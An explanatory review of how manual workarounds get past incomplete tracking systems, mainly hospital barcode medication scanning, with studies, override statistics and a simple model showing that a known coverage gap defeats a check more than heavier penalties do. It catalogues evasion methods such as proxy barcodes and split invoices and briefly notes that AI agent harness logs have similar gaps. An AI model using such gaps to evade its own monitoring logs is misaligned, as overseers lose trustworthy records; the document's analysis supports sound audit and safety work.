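# How manual workarounds get past incomplete automated tracking systems

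## What a tracking system records and how work gets past it

A tracking system automatically records actions or movements so that someone can check them, and sometimes block them. Hospitals scan barcodes to record which patient received which medicine. Freight carriers fit trucks with devices that log driving hours electronically, and some governments have put fingerprint readers or cameras in clinics and schools to record who came to work. Companies also log the actions of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. The harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, usually writes that log.

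Tracking systems rarely cover everything. Some sites have no scanner, some data are typed in by hand, and rules let certain people or cases through unchecked. "Bypass" is a neutral term for any way an action escapes a check, including by accident. "Workaround" is a narrower term for a deliberate departure from the prescribed way of using a system to get past an obstacle. In *Theory of Workarounds*, Alter (2014) called it "a goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to the way work runs, and noted that it could be wholly ethical, questionable or fraudulent.

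*Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviewed 84 papers and found that researchers mostly use "workaround" more narrowly, to mean another way to reach the same goal when the approved way is blocked. That definition excludes sabotage, and it excludes the hospital staff who looked up a congresswoman's records out of curiosity, because there was no approved way to do so. But applying it requires knowing what the person was trying to achieve, which a log seldom records. It is more practical to use "workaround" whatever the motive, and "evasion" for a workaround chosen to escape the check itself.

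### One dose of medicine, from order to record

*Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes how hospitals in the United States and Finland handle a medicine from order to dose. A doctor enters the order in a structured form, and software checks it against the patient's allergies and other medicines. In US hospitals, a pharmacist normally reviews the order before the nurse can take a routine medicine from the dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled cupboard on the ward. In most of Finland, nurses can give a medicine before any pharmacist has reviewed the order.

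The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) describes the bedside procedure in its September 2022 manual. The nurse scans the patient's wristband, and the software opens that patient's list of medicines due. The nurse then scans the medicine, and the software looks up the code in the hospital's drug file and checks that the patient has an active order for the drug at that dose and about that time. If everything matches, a "G" for "Given" appears in the status column.

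The status letter recorded for a dose is based on the scan, and nothing in the system detects whether the patient swallowed the tablet. The software also stores the patient, the ward, the nurse, the time and how many minutes early or late the dose was. Only the nurse can supply other items, such as the injection site or the comment required when a dose falls outside its time window.

Barcodes tear and scanners fail, so the VA also provides an "Unable to Scan" function. The nurse gives a reason, then looks the patient up by hand if the wristband won't scan. If the medicine won't scan, the nurse types in the number from its label or, if the hospital has enabled the option, can instead confirm having checked the "five rights": patient, medicine, dose, route and time. All of this is manual entry, meaning that a person types in or corrects data instead of a device capturing it. The VA warns that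 errors are more likely when staff bypass the scanner.

When a barcode is missing or unreadable, the nurse can right-click the order and have the software display the drug's code. Typing that code back in would only confirm that the order matches itself, without checking the package in the nurse's hand. According to WorldVistA, which publishes documentation of the VA's software, the log does give each event a type that distinguishes normal scans from "unable to scan" events and from those where the user bypassed the scanner by keyboard.

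### Four routes past the check

Work gets past a tracking system most simply in places the system does not reach. Partial deployment means that only some sites, people, goods or steps are connected. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) urged hospitals to extend barcode checks beyond inpatient wards, because adoption lags in areas where patients stay only briefly. The 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* keeps this recommendation. *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital* (Lindén-Lahti, Kivivuori, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2022) reports that operating, recovery and emergency rooms at Helsinki University Hospital still worked without barcodes after the new system arrived. As an invented example, suppose that a parcel company scans every pallet at its main depots but not at a yard it rents before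 Christmas. A pallet that leaves through the yard produces no scan, and the driver may not even know that scanning exists.

Elsewhere the system is in place, but the data are missing or the person being monitored enters them. Alter mentions a field technician who caused a fault and enters the code for "customer error", which Alter calls simply lying. In a hypothetical food-safety office where inspectors record when they reached each restaurant, one who arrives at 11:40 could enter 10:00. The file would have no gaps, and nobody reading it could tell that the time was false.

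Work can also get past a tracking system with permission. An override lets a user proceed without the normal check, usually with a stated reason, while an exemption is a rule that excludes a person, vehicle, day or case from the check. Dispensing cabinets need overrides because a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait for a pharmacist to review the order. ISMP says a true override starts with an order and ends with a decision not to wait for that review, but that staff often come to treat the function as routine. For example, two nurses might each take morphine on override, one for a patient in agony and the other for a patient who could wait, because the pharmacist is slow. Both choose "urgent" from the menu. Unlike the pallet in the rented yard, both withdrawals leave an entry that a reviewer can find, though the entry does not show which one was justified.

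An informal practice is hardest to detect when it produces the expected record without the act the record stands for. Suppose a warehouse requires its night guards to scan a code at each of twelve doors. The guards photograph the codes, print them on one sheet and scan the sheet in the office. Every night the log contains twelve scans at sensible intervals, though no one has walked the building. A similar practice in hospitals is scanning a "proxy" barcode, one that is not on the item or patient it identifies. In ISMP's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026), 53% of the 93 respondents reported that their hospital fully followed the advice to take steps against proxy barcodes. Respondents said one obstacle was that nurses can find images of barcodes online. The 53% figure does not show how common the practice is.

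### Complete, accurate and unaltered

People often call a log "reliable" without saying which of three properties they mean. Completeness means the log includes every relevant event. Accuracy means each entry matches what happened. Integrity means nobody has changed the entries since they were written.

The record of a hospital dose can lack completeness, accuracy or integrity, and each failure can happen without the others. If a nurse gives a tablet during an emergency and never opens the software, the record is incomplete, although every entry in it may be true. If the nurse scans the tablet and the patient then spits it out unnoticed, the record contains a false entry. If somebody later changes "Given" to "Not Given" without leaving a trace, the record loses its integrity. The VA guards against such changes by allowing only the nurse who made the entry, or a user with a manager's key,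 to undo it, and by keeping the change in an audit trail. These controls don't help when nobody scanned the tablet. Neither do digital signatures and write-once storage, which can prove that a file is unaltered even if half the events are missing from it.

Rules meant to make records complete can also make them less accurate. Alter cites insurance call centres where the software required customer details before showing a price. Staff typed dummy data to get to the next screen. These entries were worse than blanks, because a blank at least shows where information is missing.

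An honest workaround and an evasion can leave the same record. In *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, Barakat and Franklin (2020) observed nurses on a London surgical ward who could not take their scanners into side rooms, because the scanners were tethered to computer carts that infection-control rules kept out. For three patients, nurses instead scanned a barcode sticker from the patient's notes and checked the wristband by hand. Barakat and Franklin thought this could still raise the risk of treating the wrong patient. A nurse who scanned the sticker to save a walk and never checked the wristband would have produced an identical entry.

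The reasons nurses give for skipping a scan are of limited use. Respondents to the ISMP survey reported that nurses often pick the first reason on the list, such as a broken scanner. The system then records torn labels, dead batteries and haste under the same heading.

### The arithmetic of partial deployment

Coverage is the share of relevant actions that a system records at all. Small gaps at successive steps reduce it faster than intuition suggests. Suppose that a system reaches 90% of sites, that 90% of items carry a tag, and that staff scan 90% of events. If the three are independent and every site handles the same traffic, the share that devices capture automatically is

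0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. Out of 1,000 events, 100 take place at unconnected sites. Of the remaining 900, 90 involve untagged items, and of the 810 still left, staff fail to scan 81. That leaves 729 automatic entries and 271 events without one. Manual entry may fill in some of the 271, so total coverage can be higher than 73%, but those extra entries depend on whoever typed them. To capture 90% overall, each of the three steps would have to reach about 96.5%.

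Independence between the gaps is a strong assumption. Capture can be as high as 90% if the untagged items and missed scans occur at the unconnected sites, and it falls to 70% if the gaps never coincide. The distribution of traffic across sites matters more. If the unconnected tenth of sites handles three tenths of the events, capture drops to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 57%.

The choice of site matters most, because people who want to avoid a check can ship from a site that doesn't have one. Suppose half of improper shipments leave through unconnected sites. The system then captures 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%, of the shipments it was built to catch. If improper shipments are rare, the overall capture rate stays close to 73%, so a manager who watches only that rate won't notice the problem.

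Real figures for the later steps come from the London ward, where Barakat and Franklin watched nurses give 294 doses over ten morning rounds, starting four days after scanning began. Of these, 255 had a scannable barcode, and nurses scanned 243, which is 95% of the doses that could be scanned and 83% of all doses given. Both percentages are correct, but a hospital that publishes only the higher one leaves out the 39 doses with no usable barcode, including repackaged medicines that patients had brought from home. This calculation doesn't need to assume independence, because the 95% already refers only to doses with a scannable barcode. It does leave out the site step, since the comparison ward in the same hospital had no barcode scanning during the study.

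### What a missing entry means

A blank in the status column means that no one has acted on the medicine in the software, although the VA tells its nurses that it means no one has acted on the medicine. In an invented example, a ward has 1,000 doses due. Nurses give 950 and record 90% of those, which makes 855 entries and 145 blanks. Of the blanks, 50 are doses that patients missed and 95 are doses that they received. A second ward, where nurses gave only 855 doses and recorded every one, would have the same counts, so no analysis of the counts alone could tell the two wards apart.

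A missing record is easier to notice when an order has already created a line for it, because the line stays blank. If somebody gives a medicine without an order, or a truck arrives that nobody expected, there is no blank line to notice.

The usual remedy is an independent record of the same events, kept by someone the tracked party does not control. Reconciliation compares the two records to find what each is missing. If a pharmacy's stock count is down by 40 ampoules and the ward's entries account for 36, four are missing from the ward's record. If the ward recorded a dose but no ampoule was used, the dose may never have been given.

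Different kinds of evidence about workarounds can detect different cases among these. Theory can help identify where people have reason to work around a system, but not how many do. An observer on the ward can see both the sticker and the wristband check, though only in small numbers, and staff may behave differently when watched. Interviews can cover more cases, but Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk caution that what people say they do can differ from what they do. A system's own records contain many overrides, typed entries and implausible timings, but nothing on events that never produced an entry. Audits against a second source find events missing from one record, but not those missing from both. Field experiments that introduce monitoring at some randomly chosen workplaces measure how much it changes attendance or results, usually without showing how any one person got round it. Studies of a new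 mandate can follow a whole industry before and after a device becomes compulsory, including any shift towards exempt vehicles, but other changes in the same months can make the mandate's effect hard to isolate. Testers of AI agents can set the task, keep their own record of what the agent did and compare the log with it.

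## Theories of why people work around a system and use its gaps

Alter gathered more than 300 articles and revised a diagram until it fitted their examples, building a theory meant to cover most kinds of workaround. Its closest relative in economics is agency theory, which deals with how an employer can arrange a contract so that an employee acts in the employer's interest. Alter starts instead with an employee who has some discretion and must decide whether to follow the procedure this time. That decision arises when something blocks the work, when the person's goals and rewards conflict with the organisation's, or both.

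### From obstacle to consequence

The insurance call centres where staff typed dummy data can show how the steps of the theory fit together. The setting includes the organisation's wish for complete customer data. Alter also counts performance targets, rewards, monitoring and what the operators themselves care about as part of the setting.

When a caller only wants a price, a compulsory field for the caller's details becomes an obstacle. The operator feels a stronger need to get round it if it blocks an important goal, so an operator with a target for calls per hour would feel it more than one without. The operator could coax the details out of the caller, refuse the quote, or type anything the field accepts. Typing nonsense only occurs to someone who knows that the software checks whether the field is full and not whether the entry is true. The operator sees benefits, drawbacks and risks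 in each option. Monitoring affects the choice by changing how likely the operator thinks it is that somebody will notice, and ethical scruples may affect it too.

Alter borrows from the theory of planned behaviour to explain the choice. In this psychological model, people act on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect, and whether they feel able to do it. People may also choose to do nothing, which ends the process. A workaround can take seconds, such as typing a dummy name, or months, such as building a team's own software to replace the official system. Its consequences can be local, such as a caller getting a quote, or affect people elsewhere, such as an analyst later counting customers who do not exist.

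Rewards can distort a record even when nothing blocks the work. Alter cites a study of stroke patients in two New England states in the 1980s, when hospitals' income began to depend on the diagnosis instead of the services provided. The share of strokes coded as the more severe and better-paid of two diagnoses rose from 28% to 72%. More careful coding might account for part of the rise, but the study found that the method of payment had a strong effect. Deadlines can also distort records. In another study that Alter cites, project staff filled compulsory planning forms with invalid data to gain time, because they expected to know more later.

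Alter acknowledges that the theory fits its examples partly because the examples shaped it. Many of the original articles gave too little detail to confirm that the steps happened as described, and the search found no account of a workaround that someone considered but never attempted. Such cases would be the most useful for designing a check, since they could show what deters people who are tempted. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found several papers in their sample that borrowed Alter's definition, but none that used the theory.

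In *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-Enabled Business Processes*, Röder, Wiesche and Schermann (2014) looked more directly at how people decide to use a workaround, through 38 interviews in three organisations. At one hospital, the software asked doctors for a reason whenever they opened a patient's file, so that management could trace who had looked at what. On ward rounds, doctors left the field blank, typed filler characters or wrote "important". When they opened the file of a patient outside their usual group, they gave an explicit reason. Röder and colleagues concluded that employees weigh risk against benefit afresh in each situation. The doctors' behaviour fits that conclusion, but it also makes the recorded reasons a poor guide to misconduct, because someone snooping on a neighbour has an incentive to write a convincing one.

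### What people enter when a form does not fit

*How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani, 2025) is a controlled study that separates the obstacle from the rewards. The researchers asked 15 people to copy prepared records into three small programs, for exam grades, new employees and conference registrations. Each program came with 26 records, 15 of which the researchers had made awkward. For example, an exam total came to 105 where grades stopped at 100, and a new employee had an allowance of minus one hour of remote work. The instructions did not mention workarounds.

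Participants skipped only 22 of the 675 awkward records. For the rest, they changed the data to suit the form, used a field for something it was not meant for, explained the problem in a comment box or dropped part of the data. They combined methods on 245 records. Some of the resulting entries would mislead any later reader because they look like valid data. One workaround for a guest who wanted pasta with meat was to select "Pasta (veg)" as the nearest option, and some participants ticked "fan" for an employee whose record specified air conditioning.

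Participants nearly always reused the same type of workaround when the same kind of mismatch recurred. They also tended to spend less time on it, though the correlation was weak (−0.38). A recurring obstacle may therefore distort the data in the same way each time, which an analyst is more likely to notice than scattered errors. Zaheri and colleagues also report a strong correlation (0.76) between workaround type and the quality of the resulting data. That figure adds little, because they ranked the types after looking at the same data, and one type consists of losing data.

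Most participants had studied computer science, and none could gain from a false entry or be penalized for one. The study therefore shows how people behave when they want to finish a form that does not fit. It does not show how often this happens at work or what people do when they want to avoid a check.

### Resistance, repair and redesign

Researchers disagree about why people work around systems, and how an organisation should respond depends on who is right. *Tricks or trompe l'oeil?*, by Sobreperez, Ferneley and Wilson, examines workflow systems that give managers data for planning and costing, and treats workarounds as a form of resistance to surveillance. The best argument for this view is that a system which records people's work also shifts power away from them. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk describe a 2008 study by Alvarez of a company-wide software system that took control away from staff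 and undermined their professional identity. The staff devised creative workarounds that gave them back a sense of skill. If people work around a system because they have lost control, a faster scanner or a better form will not stop them.

Others see workarounds as repairs without which work would stop. In Gasser's 1986 study of computing in routine work, which Alter cites, engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes that carried hot fluids. They got correct results by entering false temperature coefficients, as though the pipes would run cold. Alter also mentions a company whose purchasing software could not issue an order for zero dollars, so staff priced free goods at five dollars. In another study, call-centre agents talked of "lying to the computer" to get past screens that did not suit the caller, which the researcher saw as expedience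 rather than resistance.

However, someone who works around an obstacle may not know what it is for. At an AT&T switching station that served New York's airports, the alarms that warned of battery use had been disabled because of false alarms. When the power failed, the missing warning was one of several errors that let a manageable fault ground flights for 85,000 passengers.

Ferneley and Sobreperez (2006), in *Resist, Comply or Workaround?*, tried to join the two views by treating resistance and the workaround as separate stages. Resistance comes first, and its purpose may be to deceive or to improve the work. The workaround that follows may be essential to the task, harmless to the data, or a way to avoid something tedious. They illustrate this last kind with an audit at a UK hospital, where the computer records for one ward showed only six patients. The nurses were not hostile to the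 system, but they put nursing ahead of data entry, which left the record useless. The scheme traces every workaround back to resistance, a connection that most of the theoretical papers reviewed by Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk did not make.

When people repeatedly work around a system, they may be showing its designers how to improve it, much as a track worn across grass shows a planner where people want to walk. The planner can fence off the track or pave it. *Digital Desire Paths* (Wiesche, Böhm and Schermann, 2024) applied this idea to software at a hospital and a carmaker, using 28 interviews and some observation. Doctors at the hospital broke its privacy policy by copying patient records to USB sticks so that they could finish paperwork at home. When the IT department disabled the USB ports, the doctors switched to e-mail, which the hospital could not block because it needed it for everything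 else. The department then tacitly accepted the doctors' own habit of marking sensitive records with a "VIP flag" and leaving those at the hospital, while still taking other records home.

Engineers at the carmaker moved between secured workstations and stayed logged in all day to avoid repeated logins. The IT department then made them insert a company ID card. Some reported their card lost, got a replacement and left the old one in the slot, where it kept working for a while. When IT staff began walking round and confiscating the cards, engineers broke them so that the piece in the slot was hard to see.

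Wiesche and colleagues consider the hospital a success because its designers learned from the workaround. But they don't report how many records leaked before and after, and the doctors were still violating the privacy policy. A workaround also officially stops being a problem when the organisation stops objecting to it. The carmaker case gives stronger support for a narrower claim, that closing one route while leaving the burden in place can push people to another that is harder to see. It doesn't show whether the workarounds were resistance or repair, because nobody tried removing the repeated logins.

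### Why managers tolerate workarounds

Organisations often leave such routes open when they could close them. Röder et al. (2014), in *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds*, looked for the reasons in 22 interviews at a hospital and in a retail supply chain. They examined four workarounds that management had the means to stop. Two were the doctors' downloads and whole wards' daily use of a standard password meant for emergencies. In the supply chain, buyers ordered from their own forecasts because they distrusted the official ones, and fashion companies collected product data on spreadsheets instead of in the standard tool.

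Managers were more likely to tolerate workarounds that made work more efficient. Doctors who took records home got more done, and medical students could print files and write letters if somebody lent them a password. Managers were less likely to tolerate workarounds that risked legal or financial trouble, which is why they would not accept the download of a famous patient's record. When a system implements a procedure badly, managers can also blame it for workarounds they chose not to stop, so Röder et al. call the system a "scapegoat". Everybody may therefore know about a gap that has stayed open for years.

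The study proposes a model but does not test it, and the evidence behind it is thin. Eight of the ten people interviewed at the hospital were physicians, and the other twelve interviewees were consultants and retailers, so much of the material is other people's view of what managers think. The hospital also appears to be the one that Röder and colleagues and Wiesche and colleagues describe, because all three publications list five junior and three senior physicians, one security specialist and one IT director. Where the three publications agree about the hospital, they should therefore count as one source.

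Managers sometimes take part in workarounds as well as tolerating them. Alter cites a study of a sales tracking system in which first-line managers helped decide whether a sale was recorded in this quarter or the next, and who got the credit, so that everyone looked good to senior management.

### Discretion in public offices

Researchers have long studied how government workers bend procedures. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) dealt with teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have more cases than they can handle and rules that cannot cover every case. They ration their time and sort people into rough types, and Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy the public receives. On this account, discretion is part of the job, and adding rules cannot remove it.

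A tracking system can make it hard to exercise that discretion openly. Alter cites a children's service where social workers under pressure to meet targets logged some cases as completed while holding them for further review. A child welfare service had seven days to finish each initial assessment, which was often too short for complex cases. It created a category called "Review Initial Assessment" that hid the need for more work, so a regulator reading the figures would have seen assessments finished on time.

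In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands to examine what happens to discretion when software takes over decisions. Officials first moved from the counter to a screen, where forms and decision trees guided them. Later, the system handled routine cases from start to finish. For example, a camera could record a speeding car and the software could issue the fine. Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion then passes to the people who design the system and turn the law into code, and that the usual legal safeguards do not cover them well.

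This shift changes where a bypass is likely to happen. An official who cannot alter the decision may still control what the system records, for instance by choosing a category or never opening a case. Designers decide in advance which cases are exempt, and one such decision can affect thousands of people.

### A model of a known gap

These theories describe motives but give no way to work out when a gap defeats a check. A simple model can illustrate it. Suppose that a forbidden act, such as diverting a shipment, brings the actor a benefit b. The system's coverage is c, a recorded act leads to a penalty F with probability p, and an unrecorded act goes unpunished. If the actor cannot choose where the act falls, the expected penalty is cpF, and the act does not pay when b is below that amount. With b = 20, c = 0.95, p = 0.5 and F = 100, the expected penalty is

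0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5,

so the check deters the act comfortably.

Now suppose the actor knows of a place the system does not cover and can move the act there at a cost k of 5, perhaps the price of a longer drive. The tracked route costs an average of pF = 50. The actor chooses the cheaper route and goes ahead whenever b exceeds the smaller of k and pF. Here b is 20, so the actor uses the gap and gains 15. Coverage no longer affects the decision, as long as some known gap remains.

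| Change to the example | Expected penalty if the actor cannot choose | Cheapest route if the actor knows the gap | Does the act pay for someone who knows the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Penalty doubled to 200 | 95 | 5 | Yes |
| Coverage raised to 99% | 49.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Cost of reaching the gap raised to 25 | 47.5 | 25 | No |
| Spot checks catch 20% of acts in the gap | 48.5 | 25 | No |

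Modest spot checks inside the gap affect someone who knows about it, while doubling the penalty or tracking most of the remaining sites does not, even though both look like progress.

Gaps in real systems can take very little effort to use. In the accounting processes that Röder and colleagues studied, suppliers had to fill in an extra form for any invoice above $12,000. One supplier who knew the limit sent two invoices for $6,000 each, so avoiding the form took only the trouble of writing a second invoice. Some of the organisation's own employees also split entries when they could not find the right account. The organisation tried to keep the limit low and look for repeated payments, but a lower limit means more supplier records to maintain, and one interviewee estimated that there were already about 24,000, many of them virtually unused. People also split entries to get past safety limits.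 Alter cites a study of five nursing homes where software blocked excessive doses, and staff entered several smaller doses of the same medicine to reach the full amount instead of consulting the pharmacist or doctor.

A known gap also spoils the statistics. Suppose that a company sends 10,000 shipments, of which 200 are untracked, and that 100 of the 10,000 are diversions. If the diversions were spread evenly, 98 of them would be among the 9,800 tracked shipments, and the tracked rate would equal the true rate of 1%. If 60 of the 100 move to the untracked shipments, only 40 remain among the tracked ones, and the tracked rate is

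40 / 9,800 = 0.41%.

A manager who compared this rate with an earlier one of 1% would conclude that tracking had cut diversion by more than half, although the number of diversions had not changed. Among the untracked shipments, 60 out of 200, or 30%, were diverted. An auditor who inspected 50 tracked shipments at random would most likely find no diversions, but would find about 15 in 50 untracked ones.

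The model leaves out honest motives. The analysts who entered false pipe temperatures gained nothing from escaping a check, and a heavier penalty might only have led them to hide a necessary correction. The model also leaves out scruples, which keep some people from diverting a shipment however much they would gain. People can exploit a gap only if they know about it, though an unknown gap still causes accidental losses. Alter mentions interns who passed a list of workarounds on to their successors, and each copy of such a list lowers k for the next person. The model also treats p as fixed, but managers who benefit from a workaround can lower p by not checking.

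## What observers saw nurses do with barcode scanners

An observer can easily compare a hospital medicine round with the rules, because the hospital writes down each step and the observer can note at the bedside which ones the nurse takes. Barcode medication administration is the general name for the bedside scanning that the VA's manual describes. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) adds that nurses first scan their ID badges to open the system, and that they should check the medicine's label against the electronic record before scanning it. If the patient, medicine and order do not match, the computer sounds or displays a warning. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the warning and enter a reason.

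Lichtner and Dowding point out in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the software can prevent an error only if the nurse completes every check before giving the dose, and does so for one patient at a time. Scanning afterwards still fills in the record, but it can't stop a wrong dose. A nurse who scans medicines for several patients together can mix them up after the software has approved them.

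### Fifteen ways round the scanner

Koppel and colleagues worked between 2003 and 2006 at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and at four East Coast hospitals with 929 beds between them. At two of the five hospitals, they made 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses as they gave medicines. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, IT staff and nursing managers, some of whom worked at another East Coast hospital. Two of the researchers also sat in on staff meetings about the scanners.

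At the Midwestern hospital, a team that included nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers did a failure mode and effects analysis. They mapped the whole process, listed the ways each step could fail and worked out what each failure might do to a patient. They listed 202 possible failures, 92 of which involved the barcode system. The researchers also obtained the override logs of the four East Coast hospitals for December 2005.

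Koppel and colleagues listed 15 types of workaround from all this material and recorded which methods they had used to find each type.

| Kind | Workaround | Did observers see it? | Was it in the override logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | Scanning a medicine without reading its name and dose against the patient's list | Yes | No |
| Omitted step | Doctors not checking the electronic record for current medicines | No | No |
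| Omitted step | Giving a medicine without reading the instructions on a further screen | Yes | No |
| Omitted step | Skipping a second person's check, or having a colleague confirm without looking | Yes | No |
| Omitted step | Not checking a new or changed order before giving the next dose | No | No |
| Omitted step | Giving a medicine without scanning the patient | Yes | Yes |
| Omitted step | Giving a medicine without scanning it | Yes | Yes |
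| Step out of order | Recording a dose before the patient has taken it | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised step | Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode kept somewhere else | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised step | Preparing, scanning and carrying several patients' medicines at once | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised step | Scanning a label after taking it off the medicine | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised step | Scanning one package several times instead of scanning each package | Yes | No |
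| Unauthorised step | Taking the scanner to the bedside and leaving the computer cart outside | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised step | Giving part of a dose and recording all of it | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised step | Turning off the warning sounds | Yes | No |

Observers saw 13 of the 15 workarounds, while the override logs contained evidence of three. A workaround appears in an override log only if the software treats the nurse's action as an exception. For example, giving a tablet with a torn barcode appears in the log because the nurse has to explain the missing scan before the software will record the dose.

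Nurses stuck extra copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply closets, clipboards, medicine carts and the scanner itself, or wore several on a sleeve. When a nurse scans one of these copies, the software records a correct scan even if the nurse then walks into the wrong room. ISMP advises hospitals to take steps against such proxy barcodes.

Some staff took all of a patient's medicines out of their packages, stuck the barcodes on their sleeves or carts and scanned them in one motion. When a patient could not swallow everything, the unlabelled leftovers accumulated on the cart as it went from room to room. Others scanned one package four times for a dose of four 50 mg tablets. The record then showed 200 mg even if one of the three unscanned packages held a different strength or a similar-looking drug.

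The logs contained partial doses because some nurses had explained them. Koppel and colleagues describe a 10 mg syringe of morphine from which the patient needs only 4 mg. Scanning the syringe automatically records 10 mg as given, and the nurse has to take extra steps to change the entry. If the nurse doesn't change it, nothing in the record shows that 6 mg is unaccounted for.

Only observation revealed one of the workarounds. Some carts were too big for the patient's room or were plugged into a socket outside it, so nurses scanned the medicine in the corridor and carried the scanner in to the patient. Any warning about the wrong patient then appeared on the cart's screen in the corridor, where nobody was looking. The software logged every warning but could not record that the nurse was in another room when it appeared.

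### One month of overrides

In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals overrode the check on the medicine in 31,772 of 307,698 administrations (10.3%) and the check on the patient in 6,035 of 142,203 (4.2%). An override means that a nurse recorded a dose without a confirming scan, so the rates include scans that failed, for example because a label was crumpled, warnings that nurses saw and dismissed, and scans that never took place. The 10.3% excludes 1,376 overrides that had ambiguous reasons or were of other kinds, such as those for doses charted after the event. Including them raises the rate to 10.8%.

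For 24,620 of the medicine overrides, more than three-quarters of the total, nurses reported only that the barcode would not scan, without specifying whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. They gave more specific reasons for the patient overrides, attributing 3,631 to a missing or unreadable wristband and 1,334 to flat batteries and other equipment failures. Koppel and colleagues caution that the override data do not measure how often workarounds or their causes occur, because they record only the explanations that staff gave.

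The researchers also identified 31 types of cause. Eleven concerned the technology, such as confusing beeps and batteries that ran down. Three concerned the task, twelve the organisation, two the patient and three the surroundings. Pharmacies sent the wrong size of tablet, wristbands got chewed or soaked, and labels reminding staff to scan covered some barcodes. Giving a medicine without scanning it was linked to 19 of the 31 causes, so fixing the batteries would still leave 18 reasons for doing it.

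Koppel and colleagues concluded that none of the workarounds they identified were malicious and that many came from poor design. Their evidence for poor design is good, since they saw the oversized carts and covered barcodes themselves. Their evidence that no one acted maliciously is weaker. Nurses knew that a researcher was studying how they gave medicines, so someone stealing morphine would have avoided doing it while observed. Much of what the study reports about motive also comes from staff explaining their own actions, and someone stealing morphine would have lied about why they used a workaround.

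The scanners also did much of what the hospitals bought them to do. In the year from June 2006, the four East Coast hospitals logged 23,828 warnings after which the user apparently changed the medicine or the patient instead of overriding, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Nurses who scanned a copied wristband gave up part of this protection, but the study cannot show how much because it does not report how often observers saw each workaround.

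### The link with medication errors

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround might cause but did not count them. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues counted both workarounds and errors in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). Observers in four Dutch hospitals watched nurses give 5,793 medicines to 1,230 patients between 2014 and 2016. The observation was disguised, meaning that the nurses did not know what the observers were really looking for.

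Nurses used at least one workaround in 66% of the 5,793 medication administrations. A second analysis of the same data by the same group, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), gives 62.7%. The most common workaround was not scanning at all (36%), followed by not scanning patients who had no wristband (28%). Nurses also scanned the wrong item, scanned one item several times or ignored warnings.

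Errors were more common when nurses used a workaround. After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The odds of an error are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If nurses made errors in 10% of doses given without a workaround, a figure invented for illustration, the odds would be 10/90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 3.06 gives odds of 0.34, which corresponds to errors in about 25% of doses given with a workaround, or 2.5 times the rate without one.

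The study found an association between workarounds and errors, but it does not show that the workarounds caused the errors. Nobody assigned nurses at random to scan or not to scan, and the same trouble on a ward could lead to both a workaround and an error. This is a serious possibility because 78% of the errors were omissions, in which a patient does not receive a dose that is due, compared with 8% for drugs that nobody had ordered and 6% for wrong doses. Although a scanner can stop a nurse from giving the wrong tablet, it doesn't help when a tablet is missing from the cart. A nurse who has to look for the tablet may skip scans to make up time and still omit the dose.

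Workarounds can plausibly cause omissions too. A nurse who records a dose in the corridor and is then called away may never give it, and the next nurse to read the record will think the patient has had it. The 2020 analysis found more workarounds on evening rounds, but this doesn't show whether workarounds cause mistakes, because nurses who are short of time in the evening might take more shortcuts and make more mistakes independently.

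*The impact of Barcode Medication Administration on Patient Safety* (Mahmoud, 2025) describes a study of UK hospitals that has produced 13 proposed explanations of how particular circumstances lead nurses to use scanners in ways that increase or reduce errors. In October 2025, researchers were testing these explanations.

### Two wards in Norway

*Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2021) covered how nurses dispensed medicines as well as how they gave them to patients. Between October 2019 and January 2020, two observers accompanied 44 nurses on 38 medicine rounds at a 700-bed Norwegian hospital and watched them give 884 medicines to 213 patients. Nurses on these wards also dispensed the medicines, labelling single doses and placing them in each patient's drawer on the cart before the round.

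Of the 884 medicines, 688 had a barcode, and nurses scanned 625 of these (91% of the barcoded medicines and 71% of the total). They scanned the wristbands of 170 patients (80%). These figures combine two wards, whose rates differed.

| | Cardiac and geriatric wards, in the order reported: ward 1 | Ward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines with a barcode | 373 of 447 (83%) | 315 of 437 (72%) |
| Barcoded medicines that nurses scanned | 319 of 373 (86%) | 306 of 315 (97%) |
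| Patients whose wristbands nurses scanned | 85 of 94 (90%) | 85 of 119 (71%) |

Nurses on Ward 2 scanned 97% of medicines, a higher rate than on the other ward, but they scanned a smaller share of patients. They gave medicines to more than a quarter of their patients without using the scanner to check who they were. A manager who saw only the medicine figure would have thought Ward 2 was the safer ward. The scanners were attached to the laptops on the carts, and nurses often left the bulky carts in the corridor when they had only one or two medicines to give.

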